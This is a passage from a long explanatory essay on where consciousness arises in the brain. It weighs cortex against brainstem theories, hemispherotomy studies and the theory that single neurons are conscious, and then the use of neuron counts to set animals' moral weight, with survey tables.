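The main rival of IIT is the global neuronal workspace theory. Both theories can explain why consciousness does not depend on the cerebellum. On the workspace theory, the cerebellum is not part of the network that spreads information through the cortex. Highfield (2026) explains in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that the theories differ about the cortex, with IIT emphasising the densely connected sensory regions at the back of the head and the workspace theory emphasising regions towards the front.

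A group called Cogitate brought together supporters of both theories, who agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with a scanner, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. They published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

If IIT is right, regions at the back of the cortex should stay synchronised for as long as a person sees the picture. Those regions carried information about the picture throughout, but they did not stay synchronised. If the workspace theory is right, the front of the cortex should burst into activity when the picture appears and again when it disappears. There was generally no second burst, and the front carried only some of the information about what people saw.

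Neither theory did well, though supporters of each can revise the details. The argument over IIT has been especially bitter. According to *Scientific American*, some researchers called the theory pseudoscience and tried to remove it from the field. Highfield describes an October 2026 paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argue that the grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

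The Cogitate test compared regions of the cortex with one another, so it couldn't show whether the cortex is the right place to look for consciousness. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, mentions the test as background to a proposal that the cortex is the wrong place. But the failure of two theories about the cortex wouldn't by itself support the brainstem.

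### Cortex or brainstem

Merker, who used cats without a cortex to argue that the upper brainstem produces basic experience, also wrote about children with hydranencephaly. These children lose most of their cerebral hemispheres before birth, often because the blood supply is interrupted, and fluid fills the space. Merker spent a week with five families on a trip to Disney World. The children were awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed when they were pleased, fussed and arched their backs when they were not, and responded differently to familiar people and strangers.

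Critics reply that a few islands of cortex usually survive in these children and might account for what Merker saw. Merker answers that the children's abilities don't match the surviving areas. Some of the visual cortex often survives while the auditory cortex does not, yet the children typically hear better than they see, so the remaining cortex probably doesn't explain their behaviour. But as with the cats, we still don't know whether the behaviour involves experience. The children also lost most of their cortex early enough that other parts of the brain could have taken over some of its functions.

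The neuroscientists Marshall Devor in Jerusalem and Mark Baron at Harvard extended Merker's position in *Brainstem Theory of Consciousness*, published in *The Neuroscientist* in August 2026. They propose that the brainstem produces the basic feeling of being a conscious subject, which they call the "me inside", and that the cortex supplies much of what the subject is aware of. Dolan reported on the paper on 4 November, and Starr (2026) did so a day later in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*.

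Their main argument is about pain. When surgeons stimulate the cortex of an awake patient with a weak current, the patient may see flashes or hear sounds that aren't there, but almost never feels pain, even when the stimulated region is one that is active when people are in pain. Unlike sight and hearing, pain also has no area of its own in the cortex. Dolan adds that one patient with extensive damage to the areas researchers associate with pain still felt it fully. In an experiment Devor led in 2001, tiny doses of an anaesthetic injected into one spot in a rat's brainstem produced a state like general anaesthesia.

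These are good reasons to doubt that pain depends on one particular patch of cortex, but weaker reasons to think it depends on the brainstem. Stimulating the cortex does occasionally cause pain. In 2012 Laure Mazzola and colleagues reported on more than 4,000 stimulations of the cortex in people with epilepsy. About 1.4 per cent caused pain, and these were all in one region in and around the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a deep fold. Pain may also need a pattern of activity across many regions, which a current at one point would rarely produce.

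If the failure to cause pain by stimulating the cortex suggests that pain arises elsewhere, then success in causing flashes and sounds suggests that seeing and hearing arise in the cortex. Devor and Baron can accept this, because on their theory the cortex supplies sights and sounds. But it is then unclear why pain should be different, since a subject seems to be aware of pain much as they are aware of a flash.

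Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "phenomenal consciousness." Dolan says that Devor and Baron use the term for the underlying sense of being an observer, which remains when we close our eyes and cover our ears. They use "access consciousness" for the particular sights, sounds and memories we are aware of. But "phenomenal consciousness" can also mean having any experience, including seeing a flash. So even if Devor and Baron are right that the brainstem produces a bare sense of existing, the cortex could still produce most human experience.

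The usual reply to evidence from the brainstem is that the brainstem works like a power supply, keeping the cortex running without producing experience itself. That would explain why a small injury there causes a coma, and why the injection knocked out the rats. *Mapping the relay stations of human consciousness* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which deep structures act as relay stations for the cortex, which fits this picture. Such structures might be good targets for treatment. In 2007 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported that a man who had been barely responsive for six years began to speak and eat again after they stimulated his thalamus. A steady train of electrical pulses carries very little information, so his improvement suggests that the thalamus was helping other regions to work. However, he is only one patient, and the thalamus is not the brainstem.

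Patients who lose most of their cortex as adults raise a difficulty for the brainstem view. After a long cardiac arrest, for example, some people have a working brainstem but a badly damaged cortex. They open their eyes, and they sleep and wake in cycles, but they show no sign of awareness. The usual view is that they probably feel nothing, while the brainstem view implies that many of them may still have raw experience, which is possible but hard to check. Lack of oxygen generally damages the thalamus too, so these patients do not show exactly what happens when only the cortex fails.

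The dispute has practical consequences. Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site, recommends that anaesthetists also track signs from the brainstem, because most monitors record only the cortex. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues from the early development of deep brain structures that a simple kind of feeling may begin in the last three months of pregnancy. Cottier (2026), in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?*, expects "the consciousness club" of species to get much bigger if the deep-brain view is right.

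The brainstem's neurons are among the 1 per cent of human brain neurons that lie outside the cortex and cerebellum. If the brainstem alone produces basic experience, more than 99 per cent of our neurons are unnecessary for it, and a human needs fewer neurons to feel something than a cat has in its whole brain.

### A hemisphere cut off from the rest

Researchers can also approach the question through the operation that disconnects half of the cortex. Surgeons cut the hemisphere's links to the other hemisphere, the thalamus and the brainstem, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply, and the tissue survives for years. It can't move anything or report any experience, and it receives almost nothing from the senses, though in some patients the nerves for smell remain. The patient, whose other hemisphere still works, can't report on it either. The disconnected hemisphere might be asleep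 or dreaming.

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from electrodes on the scalps of ten awake children before and after this surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The later recordings date from about seven months to three years after the operation.

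The team measured how the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. Roughly, the relationship is

power at frequency f ∝ 1 / f^b

Activity at 10 cycles a second has a tenth of the power of activity at 1 cycle a second if b is 1, and a hundredth if b is 2. A higher b means slow waves dominate, as in deep sleep, under many anaesthetics and in patients who are awake but unresponsive.

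After surgery, b was higher on the isolated side than on the other side in all ten children. The children were awake during the recordings, and some were watching cartoons. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while activity on the isolated side fell between the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep. However, the isolated side's slow waves were smaller and longer than in real sleep, and it lacked spindles, which are brief bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus.

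Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. They cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of awakenings from the deepest sleep produced no report of any experience, but about 30 per cent did. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, can also have large slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes could miss a small region that behaves differently. In these children, the diseased half was also a little slower before the surgery.

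Brain scans by Bauer and colleagues, however, gave weak evidence that the isolated hemisphere could be conscious. Activity in regions of its default-mode network, which becomes more active when people daydream or remember, still rose and fell together. Only eight of the 26 isolated hemispheres were intact enough for this analysis. The team considers such activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and the opposition between this network and other regions was weaker than in healthy people.

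The two teams disagree about how much we can learn from the network. Bauer and colleagues cite studies in which it breaks down under anaesthesia, while Colombo and colleagues cite others in which it survives in sleep, anaesthesia and even coma. The slow waves seem to be better evidence, because researchers have woken sleepers and checked which patterns go with reports of not dreaming. But they checked this only in people whose cortex was still connected to the thalamus and brainstem.

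If the isolated cortex is unconscious, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a human cortex needs only enough neurons to be conscious. Half of a healthy human cortex has about 8 billion neurons, more than 30 times as many as a cat's whole cortex. Disease would have reduced that number in these patients, but probably not to a cat's level.

The result doesn't settle whether consciousness depends on the cortex or the brainstem. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other half and stayed awake, so Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from deeper structures. A supporter of the cortex will say that the isolated cortex has lost input it needs to produce consciousness. Devor and Baron could say that it has lost the part of the brain that does the experiencing.

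### Needed parts and the place of experience

If the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds. Nobody now thinks that experience takes place in the heart, because we know that it pumps the blood that brings neurons the oxygen they need to work, and an artificial pump can do this well enough. So an injury that ends consciousness shows that the injured part was needed, but not that experience happened there.

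Injuries to the brainstem can't show whether it only supports consciousness, as the heart does, or does something more, but replacing its signals artificially might. If a crude artificial signal could replace everything the upper brainstem sends to the cortex, and the patient then reported ordinary experience, the brainstem would seem to play only a supporting role. If only a device that copied the brainstem's own detailed activity worked, that would count in favour of Devor and Baron's view. No one can do this experiment, and stimulating the thalamus is only a distant approximation.

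Embodied theories of consciousness raise a more basic objection, that looking for a particular part of the body may be a mistake. The interviewer in *Nautilus' Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) says Antonio Damasio's work since the early 1990s has suggested that feelings such as hunger and pain may be the foundation of consciousness. These feelings concern the state of the whole organism. *I sync, therefore I am* (Young, Ericson and Schooler, 2026) reviews research on how rhythms in the brain and body synchronize in ordinary consciousness and in its disorders. On a strong version of this view, the whole organism is conscious, rather than any particular cells in it.

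Consciousness could still depend on signals from the body, even though people with severed spinal cords remain conscious. Their brains still receive signals from the heart, lungs and gut through the vagus nerve, which doesn't pass through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. People can also stay conscious after losing a single organ, but they might not if the brain lost all its signals from the body, just as a patient can stay conscious after losing either half of the cortex but perhaps not both.

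Still, evidence that the body influences experience isn't enough to support the strong version. An empty stomach makes us feel hungry, but stimulating the right nerves would do the same when the stomach was full. This suggests the stomach usually causes the feeling but isn't part of it. People without a stomach can still feel hungry, and amputees often feel pain in a limb that is no longer there.

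Embodied theorists might cite the isolated hemisphere as evidence for their view, since it gets blood but almost no nerve signals from the body and seems to be asleep. But it is also cut off from the thalamus and brainstem. Colombo and colleagues note that similar slow waves appear in cortex when researchers inactivate the thalamus and leave the rest of the body in place, so losing the body's signals may not contribute to the sleep-like state.

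## The proposal that single neurons in a human brain are conscious

The neuroscientists who argue over the cortex and the brainstem agree that a human experience involves a great many neurons at once, but a few researchers deny this. Around 2000, Jonathan Edwards, a biomedical scientist at University College London, and Steven Sevush, of the University of Miami's medical school, independently concluded that each experience happens inside a single neuron, and that many neurons in the same head have nearly the same experience at the same time. Pavel Somov later reached a similar view. Edwards calls the idea single cell consciousness, Sevush calls it single-neuron theory, and Somov calls it "Neural We".

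Under Reber's theory that every living cell is conscious, a neuron may have some simple experience of its own. Edwards, Sevush and Somov go further and propose that some neurons each experience everything a person seems to experience, including the sight of a room, an aching back and the sense of being one person.

### From many signals to one cell

A neuron receives signals at thousands of synapses on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from its cell body. Each signal slightly changes the voltage of a small patch of dendrite, and these changes spread and interact. If their effect at the cell body is strong enough, the neuron fires a pulse down its axon, a single output fibre that carries the same pulse to thousands of other cells.

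Edwards (2005), in *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?*, and later Edwards and Somov argue roughly as follows:

1. An experience combines many signals. When a red ball bounces past, its colour, shape, movement and sound all belong to one experience.
2. Signals combine only where they arrive together and jointly affect something.
3. In a brain, this happens only in the dendrites of individual neurons. Between neurons, signals travel along separate fibres.
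4. So experiences happen in individual neurons.
5. Many neurons receive much the same signals, and no neuron is special, so many of them have the experience.

Edwards and Somov argue that a single neuron has enough inputs for an experience. They cite the neurobiologist Horace Barlow, who estimated in the 1970s that an experience might draw on about 1,000 signals. The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex can have up to 50,000 inputs. Sevush (2005), in *Single-Neuron Theory of Consciousness*, calculates that if only 40 of a neuron's 40,000 synapses take part in an experience, and each is either active or inactive, there are 2^40 possible patterns, or about a trillion. This shows that a neuron's inputs can carry a lot of detail, but it gives no reason to think that the neuron experiences any of it, because 40 light switches have just as many settings.

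The neuron's limited output is a bigger difficulty. Sevush cites measurements of one to three bits per pulse, far too little to describe a scene. If the experience is in the dendrites, it is unclear how a person can talk about it.

Sevush's solution is that the neurons speak as a group. Suppose that 100 neurons receive the same pattern, but that each also receives other signals, so that half of them fire and half stay silent. The number of possible groups of 50 is

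100! / (50! × 50!) ≈ 10^29

(Sevush's figure of four trillion is a mistake, and the correct figure strengthens the argument.) The pattern of firing across neurons can therefore carry a great deal of information, even though each neuron only fires or stays silent. Edwards and Somov compare this to 160,000 marines in black, each holding a white banner. Each marine has learned whether to raise the banner when an officer asks who the president is, and together the raised banners form the president's face for someone flying overhead.

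The theorists disagree about which neurons have the rich experiences that people describe. Sevush thinks that every neuron is conscious, but most have simple experiences that never influence what the person says. Sevush attributes the rich experiences to certain pyramidal cells in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, because this region receives input from all the senses, from memory and from emotion, and lies next to an area that organises speech. Edwards is less specific and expects thousands or millions of such cells.

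### Why nobody would notice

Edwards and Somov see no reason to expect that thousands of subjects sharing a head would notice one another. No subject feels another's experience, and the same would hold for two neurons in one brain. The brain has signals for the position of a hand or the passing of time, but none for how many of its own neurons are receiving a given pattern. Each conscious neuron would receive the message that there is one person here, and would have nothing to compare it with.

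The neurons wouldn't quarrel over what to do either, because each contributes to the outcome and then receives signals about what the body did, which it takes to be its own decision. In the lecture abstract *Why neither brains nor computers can be conscious, but cells might be*, Edwards (2006) adds that each cell is an observer and that only the whole colony thinks.

This reply succeeds, but if one subject and a million subjects would feel exactly the same, introspection can't support the theory either. The case for the theory has to rest on the argument about combining signals.

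### William James and the pontifical cell

William James discussed an early version of the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), while attacking the theory that small feelings add up to a large one. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence and having each think hard about his own word. He argued that however closely the men stood together, nobody would be conscious of the whole sentence. He held that things combine only by acting together on something else.

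One solution is for the twelve men to tell their words to a thirteenth. James considered a theory of this kind, called polyzoism, on which every brain cell has its own consciousness and one "pontifical" cell receives the effects of all the others. A person's consciousness would be that cell's consciousness. James rejected this theory partly because there is no evidence of a single cell on which everything in the brain converges.

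Edwards and Sevush accept that the brain has no single "pope" cell and propose that many cells each do the pope's job. This answers the objection that no such cell exists, and it means a person can lose any one of these cells without losing consciousness. But Sevush admits that it doesn't answer James's other objection, that a cell is made of molecules just as a brain is made of cells, so it is "no more a unit" than the brain is. If a thousand neurons can't pool their feelings, we need an explanation of how a trillion molecules can.

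James later gave up the premise. In *A Pluralistic Universe* (1909), he accepted that smaller consciousnesses can be parts of larger ones, though he found this hard to reconcile with ordinary logic. Someone who accepts his later view does not need conscious neurons to explain the unity of experience.

### Is a pattern across many neurons a combination?

Most theories of consciousness assume that activity spread over a large part of the brain can amount to one experience. Edwards and Somov give several reasons to doubt this. Some theorists explain how activity in many cells could form one experience by appealing to the brain's electromagnetic field, which has no gaps between cells. Edwards and Somov reply that the field also has no gap between the brains of two people who embrace with their heads touching, yet nobody infers that they share an experience. They argue that what matters is what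 the field acts on, and that the largest thing in a brain that could respond to a detailed pattern of voltages is a single neuron's dendritic tree.

They also borrow an argument about timing from the philosopher James Blackmon. Neurons form a network because each affects the next. Events that follow one another in this way are separate, so they can't also be a single event of experience.

The weak point is the claim that signals combine only where they all arrive. Suppose an animal has to act when there is a red square on its left and a blue triangle on its right. One neuron could detect the square, another the triangle, and a third could fire when both of those do. The animal then acts on the whole combination, although no single neuron has received all of it. Similarly, none of the four connected lamps receives a signal from itself, so none receives all four signals, yet the whole system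 has a phi of 4 bits.

Edwards would answer that the third neuron receives only the information that two things are present, so the detailed colours and shapes are not together anywhere. That is true, but the disagreement is about whether they need to be. Edwards thinks a combined experience makes no sense without something that receives the combination. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks no place in the brain receives it, and that a brain which acts and reports coherently leaves no further unity to explain. Sevush concedes that if every component of an experience belonged to a different neuron, the single-neuron theory would be trivial. Johansson and Folgerø (2023), reviewing Edwards and Somov's paper, grant that integration may be necessary for consciousness but call it debatable whether it is sufficient.

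### What one neuron can compute

Edwards and Sevush are right that a great deal happens inside a neuron. For most of the twentieth century, theorists modelled it as a point that adds up its inputs, like IBM's simulated neurons. Such a unit can't do some very simple things. Suppose that it should fire for a red square or a blue triangle, but not for a red triangle or a blue square, and that it sees one object at a time. Let r, s, b and t be the strengths of its inputs for red, square, blue and triangle, and let θ be its firing threshold. It needs

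r + s ≥ θ and b + t ≥ θ, but r + t < θ and b + s < θ

Adding the conditions on the left gives r + s + b + t ≥ 2θ, but adding those on the right gives r + s + b + t < 2θ. No choice of strengths satisfies both, so the task requires more than one such unit.

A single neuron with two suitable branches can respond to a red square or a blue triangle but not to a red triangle or a blue square. Inputs for red and square arrive on one branch, inputs for blue and triangle arrive on the other, and each branch sends a strong signal to the cell body only if both of its inputs are active. Real dendrites can behave this way because they have NMDA receptors, proteins that let current in only when a chemical signal arrives and the surrounding membrane is already excited. Neighbouring inputs therefore strengthen one another and have more effect than the same number of inputs scattered across the dendrites.

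In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complex a single neuron's responses are. They used the known equations for a neuron to calculate its responses to thousands of random inputs, then trained artificial neural networks to give the same responses, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) reports that their network needed five hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output) to imitate one rat cortical neuron, but only one when they removed the neuron's NMDA receptors. New Savanna (2026), a blog, reprints the abstract of a study in which a detailed model of one rat neuron learned to classify images and sounds. The model could also detect whether an odd number of ten inputs were on. The connected lamps follow the same rule, which no simple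 adding unit can learn.

All this work used models. In July 2026 Asako Noguchi, Satoshi Terada, Attila Losonczy and colleagues published evidence from living animals in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026). They recorded the voltage in the dendrites and cell bodies of individual neurons while mice ran through virtual environments for drops of water. The neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) describes what happened:

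| Situation | Dendrites compared with the cell body |
|---|---|
| Familiar environment | They generally matched |
| Reward moved within it | The cell body adjusted quickly, and some dendrites kept the old pattern |
| New environment | Some dendrites changed first, and the cell body followed |

The neuroscientist Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz told Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, that "a neuron itself is already a neural network." That may be a little strong for these data. Gabrielle Girardeau, who did not take part in the study, told Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, that neurons in this region are so densely connected that some of the dendrites' apparent independence could come from the surrounding network. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*,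 measured calcium in the same kind of cell and found that dendrites were usually active in step with the cell body, though less so the further they were from it. The two studies are compatible if the branches work together most of the time but can act independently when the task requires it.

### A neuron is not one place either

These findings undermine the argument for the single-neuron theory, even though a more capable neuron is a better candidate for a mind. The neuron that recognises red squares and blue triangles never brings its four inputs together. One branch combines red with square, the other combines blue with triangle, and the cell body receives a summary from each. If signals have to arrive together to form an experience, the experience belongs to the branch. The branch also acts before the cell body does, so Blackmon's point about sequence applies within the neuron too.

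*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Petrovici, 2026) reviews models in which one neuron holds several pieces of information at once in separate compartments and uses them to correct its own errors. This would help the neuron learn, but it poses a problem for the view that a neuron has a single experience.

Edwards and Somov accept that some signals may combine "piecemeal, branch by branch", but they think something must respond to the whole pattern at once. They suggest a vibration, similar to a sound wave, that occupies the dendrite's internal scaffolding. They compare this to a sitar, whose body resonates with all the strings, and to the quartz crystal in an old radio, which vibrates in response to electrical signals. The vibration would be the conscious subject and would also influence whether the neuron fires. Modern physics treats such a vibration as a single, indivisible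 thing, so they hope it avoids James's objection that a cell is not a unit.

They call this speculation, and nobody has found a vibration that plays this role. Sevush's alternative is quantum entanglement across part of a dendritic tree, which is at least as speculative. On this proposal, as on the vibration proposal, the conscious thing is not quite the neuron, since Sevush says that each experience would correspond to one entangled event, of which a neuron might contain many.

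Both versions imply that most of what a neuron does is unconscious. It builds proteins, pumps ions and repairs its membrane, and none of this shows up in anyone's experience. Edwards can say that these processes carry no signals to the vibration. Sevush places the experience in the thin outermost branches, and says that other dendritic activity affects the neuron's output without being part of the experience. This is reasonable, but people already ask why only some of the brain's processing comes with experience, and the same question now arises inside the cell.

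Masi (2023), another reviewer, raises Reber's question of what makes neurons special, and suggests that the complexity of the network might matter more than the type of cell. The cerebellum provides some support for this. Its Purkinje cells receive more than 100,000 synapses each, more than any pyramidal cell, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious. Edwards could reply that Purkinje cells have experiences too, or that they receive the wrong kind of signals. Either way, we can't use the number of inputs to identify which neurons have *our* experiences.

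### What an experiment could show

Sevush deserves credit for making predictions. If the theory is right, some prefrontal neurons should each receive signals from every source that contributes to experience, including all the senses, memory and emotion. Researchers have found neurons there that respond to combinations of sight, sound and touch, but nobody has found one that receives everything. Many neurons should also receive nearly the same pattern of signals, laid out in the same order along their branches. Finally, destroying only the lateral prefrontal cortex, completely and on both sides, should end all higher consciousness. No known patient has had exactly that injury. People who lost the region on both sides to disease or surgery were unresponsive, but they had also lost much else.

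The 2025 Cogitate experiment is some evidence against Sevush's proposal, because the front of the cortex carried only part of the information about what people were seeing. A supporter could reply that the recordings were too coarse to pick up patterns within dendrites.

Failing to find such neurons would count against Sevush's version much more than finding them would support it, because the global workspace theory also gives a central role to pyramidal neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex. We would expect broad convergence there whether the experience belonged to each cell or to the network. Edwards's 2005 prediction that the computation inside cells would not be purely digital doesn't distinguish the two views either. Work on dendrites has largely confirmed it, but most of the researchers who did that work think consciousness belongs to networks.

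The theories' predictions differ most clearly in a version of Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. Suppose each chip reads the incoming signals one at a time before it computes whether to fire. A functionalist would expect the person's experience to continue, but Edwards would expect it to stop, since the signals would no longer act together anywhere. The person would say the same things in either case, so even this experiment would not show who was right.

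### Comparing neurons across species

Whether or not the theory is correct, the research on dendrites creates a problem for comparing animals by their neuron counts. Such comparisons treat all neurons as equivalent, but some neurons do much more than others.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, tried to measure the difference. They took detailed computer models of 12 human and 12 rat cortical neurons, fed them random inputs, and trained a small network of fixed size to predict when each would fire. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the neuron. They scored its predictions by a standard measure of accuracy, A, where 1 is perfect, and converted this to an index:

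complexity = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) / 2

A neuron that the network predicts almost perfectly (A = 0.999) scores 0, and one that it predicts less well (A = 0.9) scores 1. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the network's errors were about twice as large for human neurons as for rat neurons. On the data page for the published version, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the lowest human score (0.31) is above the highest rat score (0.25).

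The total surface area of the dendrites explained about three quarters of the variation in the scores. Human neurons also have NMDA receptors that respond more steeply. When the team gave human neurons rat synapses, the gap narrowed but did not close. Other work fits this. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of one type of human cortical neuron have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents. *Of mice and men* compares reconstructed pieces of human and mouse cortex and finds that the human neurons form more complex networks despite being more thinly spread. The shape of the dendrites seems to matter, and neither the number of neurons nor their size accounts for the difference.

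The index measures how hard a neuron is to imitate, but some things, such as the weather, are hard to imitate without computing anything useful. The models also left out some of the electrical activity that real dendrites generate. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports that human neurons have more computing power than those of "other mammals", but the team compared them only with rats. Nobody has published the same index for a cat, an elephant or a bee, so we can't correct the neuron counts for those animals.

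Correcting neuron counts for independent branches could easily change the order of species. If one species had 100 million cortical neurons with 50 independent branches each, and another had 400 million with 10 each, the second would have four times as many neurons but fewer branches, 4 billion against 5 billion. Larger neurons tend to have larger dendrites, and most mammals with more cortical neurons also have larger neurons, so a neuron count probably understates some differences between species and overstates others. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, two neurons track head movements in separate compartments, so 302 may be the wrong number of units.

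Counting branches would not fix the comparison, because whether branches act independently depends on what the animal is doing. The mouse neurons seem to have behaved more like single units in a familiar environment and more like several units each in a new one, while the number of neurons stayed the same.

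## Using neuron counts to measure how much an animal feels

People still compare species by neuron count, despite these problems, because some decisions require a number. For example, to work out whether buying mosquito nets for people does more good than improving conditions for hens, a charity has to decide how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's, which philosophers call the hen's moral weight. If the scale claim is right that more neurons mean more intense experience, a neuron count could provide that weight.

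In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill suggested using neuron counts to measure how much an animal feels, as a very rough rule. The reasoning is that pain comes from activity in certain neurons, so it shouldn't matter whether those neurons are in one human or spread over 400 chickens. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (Fabiano, 2023), which supplied estimates for the book, instead treats neuron counts as the best available stand-in for intelligence, because many philosophers base moral status partly on cognitive capacity. Fabiano accepts that behaviour and neuroscience would often give a better answer for a particular species, but nobody could do that analysis for every vertebrate.

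### A human and a chicken

A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 390 times as many as a chicken, which has about 220 million. On the simplest version of the proposal, a given change in a person's welfare counts about 390 times as much as the same change in a chicken's.

Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* compares raising the welfare of ten people from six to eight on a ten-point scale with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The people gain 10 × 2 = 20 units. The chickens gain 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 units, which we divide by 390 to get about 26. Shriver gives 12.82 and concludes that the people should come first, but that figure leaves out the two-point gain per chicken. The two options would be equally good with about 3,900 chickens.

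The calculation assumes that weight rises in proportion to neurons, but it could rise more slowly. A general formula is:

weight of an animal = (its neurons / human neurons)^k

Suppose an animal's weight is proportional to its neuron count raised to the power k. If k is 1, weight is proportional to the number of neurons. If k is ½, weight follows the square root, and a human counts as much as about 20 chickens. If k is 0, every creature that feels anything counts equally. If we compare the logarithms of the counts instead, a human counts as much as only 1.3 chickens. The result also depends on whether we count neurons in the whole brain or only in the cortex (for birds, the corresponding region, the pallium).

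| Animal | Whole brain, in proportion | Cortex only, in proportion | Whole brain, square root | Whole brain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 106,000 | no cortex | 330 | 1.9 |
| Chicken | 390 | 320 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Cat | 72 | 64 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Pig | 39 | 38 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Cow | 14 | 53 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Elephant | 0.33 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

Each figure is the number of animals that would count as much as one human. Nobody seems to have counted a cow's neurons, so the cow's figures come from similar animals.

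Counting neurons in the cortex instead of the whole brain makes little difference for chickens, cats and pigs, but one elephant counts for three humans by whole-brain neurons and a third of a human by cortical neurons. The choice of formula matters far more. The logarithm seems to give small nervous systems too much weight, since it makes four or five *C. elegans* worms equal to a person. But that is a judgement about the result, and neuron counts can't show which formula is correct. Some people who use them therefore report results for several values of k.

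Some decisions are the same under any of these formulas. The blogger Scott Alexander calculated that a cow provides about 405,000 calories of meat and a chicken about 3,000, so replacing one cow means killing about 135 chickens. A cow counts as much as about 28 chickens by whole-brain neurons and about six by cortical neurons, so beef causes less harm per calorie than chicken by either measure. The calculation leaves out how long each animal suffers and how cattle affect the climate.

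Other conclusions depend entirely on the weights. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill multiplied neuron counts by population and found that humans outweigh all farmed animals, including fish, by thirty to one. Fabiano estimates that fish have 91 per cent of all vertebrate neurons alive today and humans 4 per cent. Nearly all of those fish are wild, so by the same method the interests of wild fish outweigh those of humanity by more than twenty to one, which few people would accept.

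### The case for counting, and what surveys found

Shriver sees some merit in using neuron counts as a proxy. Researchers can measure them, unlike suffering, and they correlate somewhat with abilities that may matter morally. Using them is also better than giving animals no weight, as economists usually do when they add up the costs and benefits of a policy. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears have compared the proxy to the use of consumption as a measure of human well-being. Consumption is not the same thing as well-being, but it lets economists compare large groups of people.

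Neuron counts also seemed to match people's intuitions. In Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), Alexander reported a survey of 50 people recruited through Tumblr, all of whom believed that animals have moral value. They estimated how many of each animal would have the same moral value as one adult human. The median answers were 50 cows and 35 pigs, compared with 53 and 38 based on cortical neuron counts.

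One of Alexander's readers then asked similar questions of 263 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Slate Star Codex's *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number* gives much lower medians, such as 3 for cows and 25 for chickens. David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 526 people to find out why the results differed.

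It turned out to depend on people who refused to give a number. Suppose five people answer 1, 3, 5, 100 and "no number of chickens could equal a human". If we treat the refusal as infinitely high, the median is 5, but if we drop it, the median is 4. With many refusals the difference becomes large:

| Animal | Ratio of cortical neurons | Alexander's survey | Moss and Sleegers, refusals counted | Moss and Sleegers, refusals dropped |
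|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

(Lobsters have no cortex, so their ratio uses all their neurons.)

Alexander had told people they could leave an animal blank or enter 99999, which he would read as "basically infinity", but the Mechanical Turk survey had offered no such option. He accepted this explanation in Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number* but still thought the original match was "neat".

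The medians hide deep disagreement. Depending on the animal, 14 to 33 per cent of the people in the larger survey gave it the same value as a human, and 18 to 32 per cent said that no number of them could equal one human. Few answers were near the median. Moss and Sleegers also replaced the values with a simple ranking of the animals from one to six, and the correlation with neuron counts was still very high. So the surveys show that people put these six animals in roughly the order of their neuron counts, but not that people's intuitions track the size of the differences in those counts.

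Even if neuron counts closely matched our intuitions about how much animals feel, that would be weak evidence about what they actually feel. Shriver points out that a ranking by cuteness would also match many of our intuitions, since people tend to find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, and pigs cuter than chickens. Our intuitions may favour animals that resemble us, and neuron counts could match them without either being right.

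### Shriver's case against the proxy

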